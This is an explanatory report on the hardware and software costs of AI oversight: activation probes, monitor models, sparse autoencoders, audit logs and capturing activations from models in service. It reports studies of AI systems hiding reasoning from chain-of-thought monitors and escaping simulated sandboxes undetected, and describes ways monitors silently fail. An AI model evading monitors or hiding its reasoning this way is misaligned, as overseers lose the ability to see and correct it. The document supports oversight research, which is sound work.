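# Should accelerator design and compute governance account for oversight workloads?

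## Oversight workloads and the chips they run on

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Developers use accelerators to train models and serve them to users. They also use accelerators for oversight workloads, which are computations that help them monitor, test and understand those models.

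Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to carry out AI policy. A government might require large users of computing power to report what they run, restrict chip exports, or impose duties on cloud providers. In *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give two reasons for governing AI through hardware: frontier AI requires a very large number of accelerators, and their supply chain is highly concentrated. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or beside a chip that reports on or restricts its use for security or governance. Their proposal, FlexHEG, pairs accelerators with a tamper-protected processor that checks compliance with agreed rules. Their worked example is a count of the operations in a training run. Hardware rules could in principle also cover whether a running model can be monitored, but what they should require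 depends on what the monitoring needs.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the answer comes out one token at a time. Take a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers fixed in training), 80 layers, and an internal vector for each token that is 8,192 numbers long. By the standards of 2026 this is a modest model. A token passes through it like this:

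1. The model looks the token up in a table and gets a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.
2. In each layer, an attention block computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens, mixes their values accordingly, and adds the result to the stream. The earlier keys and values come from a cache, so the model does not have to recompute them.
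3. A second block in the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, widens the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, narrows it again and adds the result to the stream.
4. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software picks one, and the cycle starts again with that token as input.

The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations, and later steps overwrite almost all of them. Only the new keys and values, which go into the cache, and the chosen token, which goes to the user, are kept. At two bytes per number, a copy of one token's residual stream takes 16 kilobytes at a single layer and 1.3 megabytes across all 80 layers, while the token's text takes a few bytes.

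### Memory, links and bandwidth

The arithmetic units work on data held in small memories on the chip, a few tens of megabytes on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. The example model's weights take 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so they sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip link, connects GPUs that share a model too large for one GPU. PCIe connects the GPU to its host, an ordinary server with a central processor, main memory and disks. Data bound for storage or a separate analysis program usually leaves through the host.

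| Path | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM to processor | 3.35 TB/s (80 GB) | 22 TB/s (288 GB) |
| GPU to other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| GPU to host | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | about 900 GB/s (half of a 1.8 TB/s link that two GPUs share) |

The H100 column comes from Nvidia's datasheet. The memory figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and the link figures come from a specification table that Wccftech published. Vendors quote link speeds as the sum of both directions, so data that only flows outward gets about half the quoted speed.

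The link to the host is seven times as fast on Rubin as on the H100, but HBM bandwidth has grown almost as much. HBM is 26 times as fast as the host link on the H100 and about 24 times as fast on Rubin. Exported activations would also have to share the link with other traffic. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a set of technical notes on the platform, gives the offloading of cached keys and values as the benefit of the faster host link.

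Some chips avoid HBM for part of the work. The Groq 3, an inference chip in the same Nvidia platform, has roughly 500 megabytes of on-chip memory running at about 80 TB/s, according to Hashrate Index. This memory is very fast, but the example model's weights alone would fill 140 of these chips.

Serving has two phases that strain the hardware differently. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and uses each weight fetched from HBM for many tokens, so arithmetic throughput limits the speed. In decode, the model generates tokens one at a time. For a single user, an H100 must then read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds and limits the speed to about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic units are mostly idle because each one-byte weight requires only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the chip could do about 590 in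 the time it takes to read that byte. Serving systems therefore batch many users' requests so that one pass over the weights serves them all, although they must still read each user's cache separately.

For oversight, this means that a little extra arithmetic on numbers already in the processor can add almost no time during decode. Delays start when those numbers have to be moved elsewhere. Capturing them is also harder because engineers speed models up by fusing kernels, the programs that run on the accelerator, so that results between steps never reach HBM. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that captures activations from models in service, and notes that a value must physically exist in HBM at the moment of capture. The tool then has to move the captured data to the host. If the model produces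 data faster than PCIe can carry it, the data backs up in GPU memory and eventually blocks the model.

### Five oversight workloads

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into three activities: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Five kinds of computation support these activities, and their hardware requirements differ considerably.

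The most familiar oversight workload is a second model that reads text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The monitor is one more model for the hardware to serve, with its own weights in HBM and its own share of chip time. Most of that time goes to prefill, since the monitor takes in a long transcript and returns a short verdict. Current accelerators suit this work well, but the text to be reviewed may be unavailable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of governance measures for models in use, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI gave outside callers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the raw version, while Anthropic offered fuller text but left it out by default on some models. These limits come from company policy, so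 a different chip would not remove them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates a property such as harmful intent. The simplest probe multiplies the residual stream by one learned vector and sums the result. In the example model, this takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 70 billion to process the token itself. Yu and colleagues cite research in which probes detected high-stakes interactions with far less compute than monitors built from language models. The difficulty is that the serving software has to give the probe the right activations from the right layer before they are discarded.

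Offline interpretability needs more computing resources, but delay hardly matters because no user is waiting for the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. One widespread tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large set, so that people can interpret them. The survey reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of weights. This requires running a model over a lot of text, saving its activations in bulk and training further networks on them. It therefore needs storage, enough bandwidth to that storage, and the kind of accelerator time used for training.

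Keeping logs for audit takes little computation, but it requires storage and some assurance that nobody has altered or dropped entries. That assurance is harder to get when the party under investigation also runs the machine. A useful log records inputs, outputs and an agent's actions, along with the model and software version that produced them. Some designs would also record activations or compact fingerprints of them.

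The last workload is re-running a computation to check it. An auditor takes a logged input, the weights and the random settings, repeats a sample of the work on another accelerator and compares the results. Each check takes about as much compute as the original computation, and the auditor needs either the weights or a trusted place to run them. Exact matches are also hard to get. Computers round the results of additions, so summing the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a different batch size or kernel can change the order. Recording a model's internal values can also change the output. When Yu and colleagues tested their capture points on a small open model, most left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing queries and keys in a 16-bit format changed it slightly because it interrupted a fused kernel. An auditor therefore has to decide how much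 difference counts as a mismatch.

### Why access to internals matters more in 2026

For several years, text was a good place to look for misbehaviour. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the chain of thought could catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might be fragile. Reassuringly, OpenAI found in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained when researchers told them to.

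The outlook was worse by the end of the year. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In the technical report behind these findings, Taylor and colleagues add that some of the properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

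In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

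A third test used simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, with a monitor that saw only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, against less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes happened in about one run in six. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that involved the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

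In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without written working as their base models get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can increase models' control over their written reasoning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's March result, in which control fell as models got more training after the base stage. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction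 and asks all frontier developers to publish such evidence for their own models.

Oversight bears on hardware because some of a model's reasoning can take place without appearing in its text. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers. Writing a token lets it carry a result into the next pass and leaves a record that anyone with the transcript can read. A model that does more in each pass has less need to write out its steps. The unwritten steps still take place, but only as activations, which the accelerator normally discards within a fraction of a second.

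None of this proves that reading activations would catch what text monitors miss. AISI's tests measured the decline of one kind of evidence and did not compare it with a replacement. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Still, the evidence from text is getting worse, which is a reason to keep access to internals possible and to find out what resources it would require.

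### Cost and obligation

Whether hardware changes the resources that oversight requires is an engineering question, and the answer can differ for each of the five workloads. The chip may also not be the obstacle. Yu and colleagues say real-time access to model internals is scarce because the infrastructure wasn't designed for it, and their remedy is software that runs on existing GPUs.

The overhead of oversight does not settle whether rules should require support for it. If a probe adds almost no overhead, developers who want one will run it without a rule, but others may still leave it out, and an outside auditor may still get no access. If the overhead is high, a rule could still be justified where the danger is great enough, or it could merely push work onto hardware it doesn't cover. Much depends on who has to be convinced. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider could serve as the trusted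 intermediary under domestic regulation, whereas between rival states there may be nobody whom all sides would allow to look that deeply into their AI programmes. A duty to keep and disclose records might therefore be enough domestically, while between rival states the evidence might have to come from the hardware itself.

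## What monitoring and interpretability cost in compute, memory and storage

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is small enough to make the costs of oversight easy to work out. It has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each number takes two bytes. A token's text takes about 4 bytes. A copy of its residual stream takes 8,192 bytes at one layer and 262,144 bytes across all 32, about 65,000 times as much as the text. For a service that processes a million tokens a second, the totals look like this:

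| What the operator saves | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 MB | 0.35 TB |
| Residual stream at one layer | 8,192 bytes | 8.2 GB | 0.7 PB |
| Residual stream at all 32 layers | 262,144 bytes | 262 GB | 22.6 PB |

A month of text would fit on one large hard disk, but storing the residual streams from every layer for the same period would take about 34,000 disks of 20 terabytes each.

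For this model, getting the data out of the GPUs is less of a problem than storing it. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and each token needs about 16 billion, so one chip can process at most about 62,000 tokens a second. At that speed it would produce 16 GB of residual streams a second, while its PCIe link can send out 64 GB a second. The copying still slows the model, by 0.4% to 6.8% in Yu and colleagues' offline tests and by about 6% in online serving.

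An operator can store much less than this. It could keep a single layer, or only the conversations that a monitor flagged. It could also keep a probe's score, which takes 2 bytes instead of the vector's 8,192, but nobody can train a new probe on old scores. The cheapest choice is often to keep the text and recompute the activations. With the text, the weights and the right software version, the operator can rerun a suspicious conversation through the model in prefill, which takes a few seconds for 40,000 tokens on one H100. The new activations may differ from the originals in their last digits, but that should rarely change a probe's result. Storing activations in advance makes more sense when the weights may later be unavailable, or when an investigator doesn't trust the operator to replay the conversation honestly.

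### Arithmetic per token

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses this approximation and estimates that a linear probe on L layers of width d takes 2Ld operations per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 16 billion operations for the model and 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 for a probe on every layer. The approximation omits attention to earlier tokens, which takes more operations as the context grows. In this model, attention adds another 16 billion operations per token at about 30,000 tokens of context.

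A sparse autoencoder needs much more compute than a probe. Its encoder compares the residual stream with every feature to find the few that are active. With 131,072 features, that takes 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 operations, or about 1.07 billion. Turning the active features back into a vector takes little compute, because the inactive ones can be skipped.

| Computation | Operations per token | Relative to the model | Weights in HBM |
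|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 16 billion | 100% | 16 GB |
| Linear probes on all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% | 0.26 MB |
| One autoencoder's encoder | 1.07 billion | 6.7% | 1.07 GB |
| An encoder on each of the 32 layers | 34 billion | 215% | 34 GB |
| A second 8-billion-weight model as monitor | 16 billion | 100% | 16 GB |

Probes add proportionally less compute and memory as models grow, because the number of weights in an ordinary transformer increases roughly with the square of its width, while the number in a probe increases only with the width.

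Different parts of the chip limit these workloads. The probes read 262,144 bytes per token and do 262,144 operations, or one per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, so the probes' speed depends on how far the activations have to move, and faster arithmetic would not help.

The autoencoder does 131,072 operations for each byte of activations it reads. It also has to read its own weights, but it can read them once for a large batch of tokens, and its speed is then limited by arithmetic.

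A second model used as a monitor needs just as much arithmetic per weight, and it also takes up HBM. Its 16 GB of weights would fill a fifth of an H100's memory, space that could otherwise hold the cached keys and values for about 122,000 tokens of users' conversations. The monitor also needs its own cache, which takes up another 5 GB for a 40,000-token transcript from an AI agent if the monitor has the same design as Llama-3.1-8B.

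### When monitors can use idle arithmetic

When one H100 generates text with Llama-3.1-8B for 64 users, each with 4,000 tokens of context, it reads 16 GB of weights and 34 GB of cached keys and values to produce one token for each user. This takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take a little over 1 millisecond at full speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 90% of the time. Each user has a separate cache, so with long conversations memory bandwidth remains the limit at any batch size.

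A monitor that needs little extra data from HBM can use the idle units and add almost no time. Linear probes meet this condition, since even reading all 32 residual streams back from HBM for all 64 users would take 5 microseconds. One autoencoder meets it fairly well. Its arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but reading its weights adds about 0.3 milliseconds, or 2%. Autoencoders on every layer would add about 10 milliseconds, and their weights would no longer fit in memory beside the users' caches. So at this batch size bandwidth limits autoencoders too. Arithmetic becomes the limit when a chip processes hundreds or thousands of tokens together, as in prefill.

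A second model that reads transcripts does most of its computation in prefill, so in principle it could use arithmetic units that another model's decode leaves idle. But its weights would still take up memory, and reading them would still use memory bandwidth.

Monitors compete with paying customers' work for idle arithmetic capacity. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked a probe on a server with two common optimisations switched on. One mixes new users' prompts into decode steps. The other is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens (eight in this case) and the large model checks them in a single pass. Both serve customers with capacity that would otherwise be idle. A monitor that appears to add no overhead on a lightly loaded server may therefore displace paying customers' work on a busy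 one, and prefill leaves little capacity idle even without these optimisations.

### Measured costs of probes

The probe in that benchmark monitors Beam, a model from the developer Reflection AI with 501 billion weights, about 23 billion of which are used for each token. The probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer, reduces them to 64 features and uses these to update a small running memory, so that each score also reflects earlier tokens. This takes 688,384 operations per token, nearly all of them in the reduction to 64 features. Beam itself uses about 46 billion operations per token, so the probe adds 0.0015% to the arithmetic.

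The overhead in service was much higher. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs with 1 to 64 simultaneous users, who received each token only after its score had arrived. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, throughput at 64 users fell by 4.8%, about 3,000 times the drop expected from the operation count alone. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A small part of the 4.8% comes from how the benchmark counts time at the end of a run. Most of it presumably comes from moving data, scheduling the probe and holding tokens back until their scores arrive, none of which is included in the operation count.

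When the probe ran on a separate fifth GPU, throughput fell by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Throughput drifted by up to 1.4% in runs without any probe, so the loss may not be real. But the operator now needs five GPUs instead of four, which lowers throughput per GPU by about 20%. This would be inefficient unless one scoring GPU could serve many copies of the model, which Alfano and colleagues did not test.

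With thresholds that flagged about 5% of harmless sessions in the calibration data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. On isolated requests, the text classifiers did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The comparison with Kimi K3 somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on over a million labelled passages and Kimi K3 worked from a written policy.

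Small models on lightly loaded hardware show a similar gap between the amount of arithmetic and the running time. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares probes on Llama-3.2-3B with the common setup of having a separate guard model screen each prompt first.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
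| With a pooling probe (about 3,000 weights) | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With an attention probe (35 million weights) | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (780 million weights) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The pooling probe combines the activations across tokens and layers, then applies a linear classifier. It needs hardly any arithmetic but adds 12% to the time, so nearly all of the extra time must come from collecting the activations and other handling.

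The gap between the probes and the guard models is large partly because Meyoyan and Del Corro sent one prompt at a time and asked for a single token of output. Llama Guard 3 adds 97 milliseconds once per prompt. If every token of a 200-token answer took as long as the first, the answer would take over 5 seconds and the guard would add less than 2%. But the guard needs 16 GB of memory however long the answer is.

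The attention probe was nearly as accurate as the best guard model on familiar data. On WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, the probe scored 88.6 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and the guard model scored 88.9. But a probe trained on WildGuardMix scored only 72.9 on prompts from another source, while one trained on that source scored 84.5. The WildGuardMix probe still did slightly better on those prompts than the guard models, though these had different training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm, and that a separate guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

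### Combining cheap and expensive monitors

Most developers who have published figures on monitoring compute now run a probe on every exchange and send only some exchanges to a language model. If the probe uses c₁ compute per exchange, the language model uses c₂, and a fraction p of exchanges reaches the language model, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + p·c₂. For a probe, c₁ is close to zero, so the average for a given language model depends almost entirely on p.

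Google's experience with its Gemini models follows this pattern. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Their probes were about as accurate as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, using the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and a language model for the cases in between. One version of this system made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that roughly 2% of prompts reached the language model. The probes did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor. Google has since deployed similar probes.

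In the same way, Anthropic has greatly reduced the compute used by its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used language models to read all inputs and outputs, which added 23.7% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues first made the system more robust by having one classifier read each answer together with its prompt, which raised the overhead by half. They then put a smaller language model in front, which used about a third as much compute as the main classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average compute was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43 of what running the main classifier on everything would use.

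In the final version, a linear probe on the model's activations replaced the smaller language model and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, and Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of the same size. They put the final overhead at 3.5% of the old classifiers' overhead, which was 23.7% of the model's own compute. That is 0.8% of the model's compute, which agrees with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. A classifier uses the same compute per token whichever model it guards, so the percentage would be higher for a smaller model.

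The system that used less compute was no easier to break. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation, though with counts this small, chance could explain much of the difference. The newer system refused only 0.05% of real queries during a month-long trial.

These savings depend on access to activations. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe used every layer, and performance got worse as they removed layers. In the Llama example, using every layer means handling 262 kilobytes per token, compared with 8 kilobytes for one layer. Alfano and colleagues needed only one layer, but their probe was nonlinear and had a memory. Earlier work at Anthropic found a similar trade-off between compute and access to activations. A detector that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of compute, about 3% in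 a 32-layer model, slightly outperformed a standalone classifier with about 25% overhead. That result came from fixed test sets, not from attackers who could adapt.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports much higher compute use, with monitoring using roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The system covers training and evaluation runs in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack abilities. Classifiers inspect activations at every generated token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated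 investigation and, finally, human review.

OpenAI does not break down the 20%, but the probes can account for little of it. The figure is probably higher than Anthropic's 1% because the tasks differ. Anthropic's classifiers check whether an exchange gives help with certain weapons. OpenAI's investigators search an agent's tool use, reasoning and full history for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and these records can be very long.

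Repeated checks take more compute. The test conversations that Alfano and colleagues used had about 19 scored passages each, so a monitor that checks every passage together with everything before it reads an average token about ten times. They assume that caching avoids 85% of this work, which reduces the computation to the equivalent of about one and a half readings per token, but the cache then has to stay in memory between checks.

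A 20% compute overhead for monitoring is large enough to affect competition. A rival that skipped monitoring could do the same work with a sixth less compute, and the gap would matter more under a legal limit on compute if monitoring counted towards it. The total extra compute OpenAI uses is hard to estimate because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

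### Offline interpretability

Work that doesn't have to keep up with users has different hardware needs. The interpretability company Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). It needed the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. These activations took up 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

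The text already existed, so Goodfire could skip decode and use only prefill, which makes full use of a GPU's arithmetic. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten servers could finish in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The speed came from SGLang, an open-source program optimised for serving models to many users at once. Goodfire modified it to copy activations out in the background, so the transfer didn't delay the model. Each server produced about 150 MB of compressed data a second, far less than a PCIe link can carry.

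For Llama-3.1-8B, the same 3 billion tokens would produce about 25 TB of activations at one layer and 790 TB at all 32. Producing them takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 14 hours on a single H100 at full speed. An autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on one layer's activations, has about 1.07 billion weights in its encoder and decoder together. Training it takes roughly six operations per weight for each token if the code doesn't exploit sparsity. That is 6.4 billion operations per token, or 40% of what running the model takes. Training one autoencoder for each layer would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 13 times as many as producing the activations, and several hundred GPU-hours at realistic speeds.

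A university group can therefore train a set of autoencoders for a small model, as long as it has somewhere to store the data. Researchers usually train several versions with different numbers of features, which multiplies the compute needed. If they study only one layer, storing the activations is worthwhile, because running the model again for each version would take 16 billion operations per token, against 6.4 billion for training the autoencoder. For a full set covering all 32 layers, running the model again would add only about 8% to the training compute. This work doesn't need a different kind of chip, because it resembles ordinary training with an unusually large amount of data to store and read back.

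Training a probe takes far less arithmetic, but memory bandwidth can still limit it. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources of training on short ones for similar results, because of the time spent moving activations. Each prompt has only one label, whether it is 500 tokens long or 100,000. In the Llama example, the activations for that label would take up 4 MB at one layer for the short prompt and 820 MB for the long one. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained on short prompts and designed probes that would still work on long ones.

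Labelling the training data also takes compute. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label over a million passages separately, working through a series of policy questions for each one. Running their 2.1 billion tokens of training data through Beam would take only about 27 hours on one H100 at full speed, so the labelling may well have taken more compute. The labels can be reused for another model, but the probe can't, because it only works on the activations of the model it was trained on.

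## Reading activations from a model in service

Reading activations is easy in research code. Most developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that lets them attach a hook to any layer. A hook is a small function that receives the layer's output each time the layer runs. Production engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, run the same models much faster, but their methods for doing so make activations hard to reach.

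### Why fast serving hides activations

One of these methods is kernel fusion. A fused kernel never writes its intermediate results to HBM, so a hook placed between its steps has nothing to read.

Fusion can also make a hook return the wrong vector. In vLLM, a Llama layer leaves its last addition to the residual stream for the next layer's fused kernel, so it returns two vectors, the MLP's output and the residual stream without that output. Khatri (2026) warns in *Undercurrent*, which presents a library for running probes on live models, that a simple hook takes the first vector and so captures the MLP's output instead of the residual stream. The probe would still return a score, but it would be meaningless.

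Attention patterns are a special case because of their size. Each layer has several attention heads, and in each head every token gives a weight to every earlier token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the full patterns for one 8,000-token prompt would take up 131 GB, more than an H100's entire memory. FlashAttention, the standard attention kernel, never stores them. It goes through the earlier tokens in blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the block's weights. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the kernel never holds the final weights, because it has to divide them by a total that it only knows after the last block. *nnterp* (2025) reports that its research interface, built on the NNsight library, also cannot read attention patterns under FlashAttention.

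Decode also makes it harder to read activations with ordinary hooks. It runs many very short kernels for each token. If the host's processor launches them one by one, the launches can take up a significant part of the total time, according to *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting serving engines faster. Engines therefore record the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph (CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for GPUs), and the GPU replays the recording for each new token. A replay runs no Python code, so an ordinary hook runs only during the recording.

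Developers can switch the graphs off, as the example code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does to read one layer of Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM, but this slows the model considerably. NNsight and TransformerLens, another research library, both launch kernels one at a time. When Blum and colleagues added a vector to one layer of the same model, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2% with their own system, which keeps the graphs.

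Graphs can also disable a monitor without anyone noticing. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, measured errors in cached keys and values while a model was running, sampling one call in 64 to reduce overhead. The line of Python that chose which calls to sample ran only while the engine recorded its graphs, and in this case it left the measurement out of all of them. The run showed no slowdown and collected no data after start-up, but it still passed their coverage check because the start-up samples covered all 28 layers. They then added a GPU counter that increases only when the measurement runs. An auditor who relies on a monitor's records would want a similar counter.

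A hook that does run receives many users' tokens at once. Suppose that in one step, vLLM processes the next token of conversation A, a 512-token piece of conversation B's long prompt, and the next token of conversation C. The hook receives one table of 514 rows, with nothing to show which conversation each row belongs to. Khatri's library works out each row's conversation and position from the scheduler's records, which list the conversations in row order and give the number of tokens already processed and the number of new tokens for each. If the model has already processed 900 tokens of A and 1,024 of B, then the first row is position 900 in A (counting from zero), and the next 512 rows are positions 1,024 to 1,535 in B. The library has to repeat this at every step, because when A finishes, the other conversations move up in the table. A mistake in this matching would attribute one user's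 activations to another.

Operators split large models across several GPUs, which also complicates monitoring. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, such as some of its attention heads, so the monitoring software has to collect the parts and join them correctly. Khatri has validated the library only with a single vLLM worker process, and by default the library does not run with more than one.

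### How DMI-Lib copies activations out

DMI-Lib, the tool that Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, avoids most of these problems by making the capture part of the model's own GPU program. It works like this:

1. Before the service starts, a developer inserts hook points into the model, with two lines of code for each. A hook point launches a GPU operation instead of a Python function, so the CUDA graph includes it and every replay runs it.
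2. When the GPU reaches a hook point, a small kernel copies the activations into a ring buffer, a fixed region of GPU memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses. The model continues with its next step.
3. The kernel also writes a 64-byte note with the location and length of the copy. A thread on the host keeps checking for new notes. The host scheduled the work, so it already has the matching conversation and token numbers in a queue of its own.
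4. Once enough copies are ready, the host transfers them over PCIe in one batch while the GPU continues to work.
5. Other threads on the host match the data to its labels, split it by conversation and write it to a database.

If the model runs on several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and host thread. The software labels every record with the GPU it came from so an analyst can combine the records later.

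The buffer fills up when the model produces activations faster than PCIe can carry them. Operators can reduce the load in advance by switching off some hook points, which removes them from the graph. If the buffer still fills up, DMI-Lib follows one of two policies. Under the completeness policy, the model waits until the host has emptied the buffer. Under the best-effort policy, the software stops recording some conversations. It can drop the newest first or give priority to conversations that match a rule, such as those whose prompts begin a certain way. The host writes its choice of conversations to a list in memory that the copying kernel reads at each step, so the graph doesn't have to change.

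### Results on small models

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, mostly on a single H100. The offline tests used 500 requests from collections of real chats and ran on Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard model library. With seven hook points in every layer, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 6.8% and averaged 3.6%, compared with averages of 46.9% for PyTorch's own hooks and 62.3% for NNsight. With one hook point per layer, DMI-Lib averaged 1.9%, and the best alternative, a hand-written generation loop, averaged 29.1%. The project's own page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, plots these results as throughput relative to an unmonitored model. If the percentages are losses in throughput, the job took about 2.7 times as long with NNsight, on average, as it would have unmonitored.

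Another test by Yu and colleagues shows where the overhead of the older methods comes from. When they replaced the ring buffer with Python functions on Qwen3-1.7B, the overhead in decode rose from 5% to 64%. About 95% of the higher figure was extra computing time, not data transfer over PCIe, because the Python functions had broken the optimised execution of the model.

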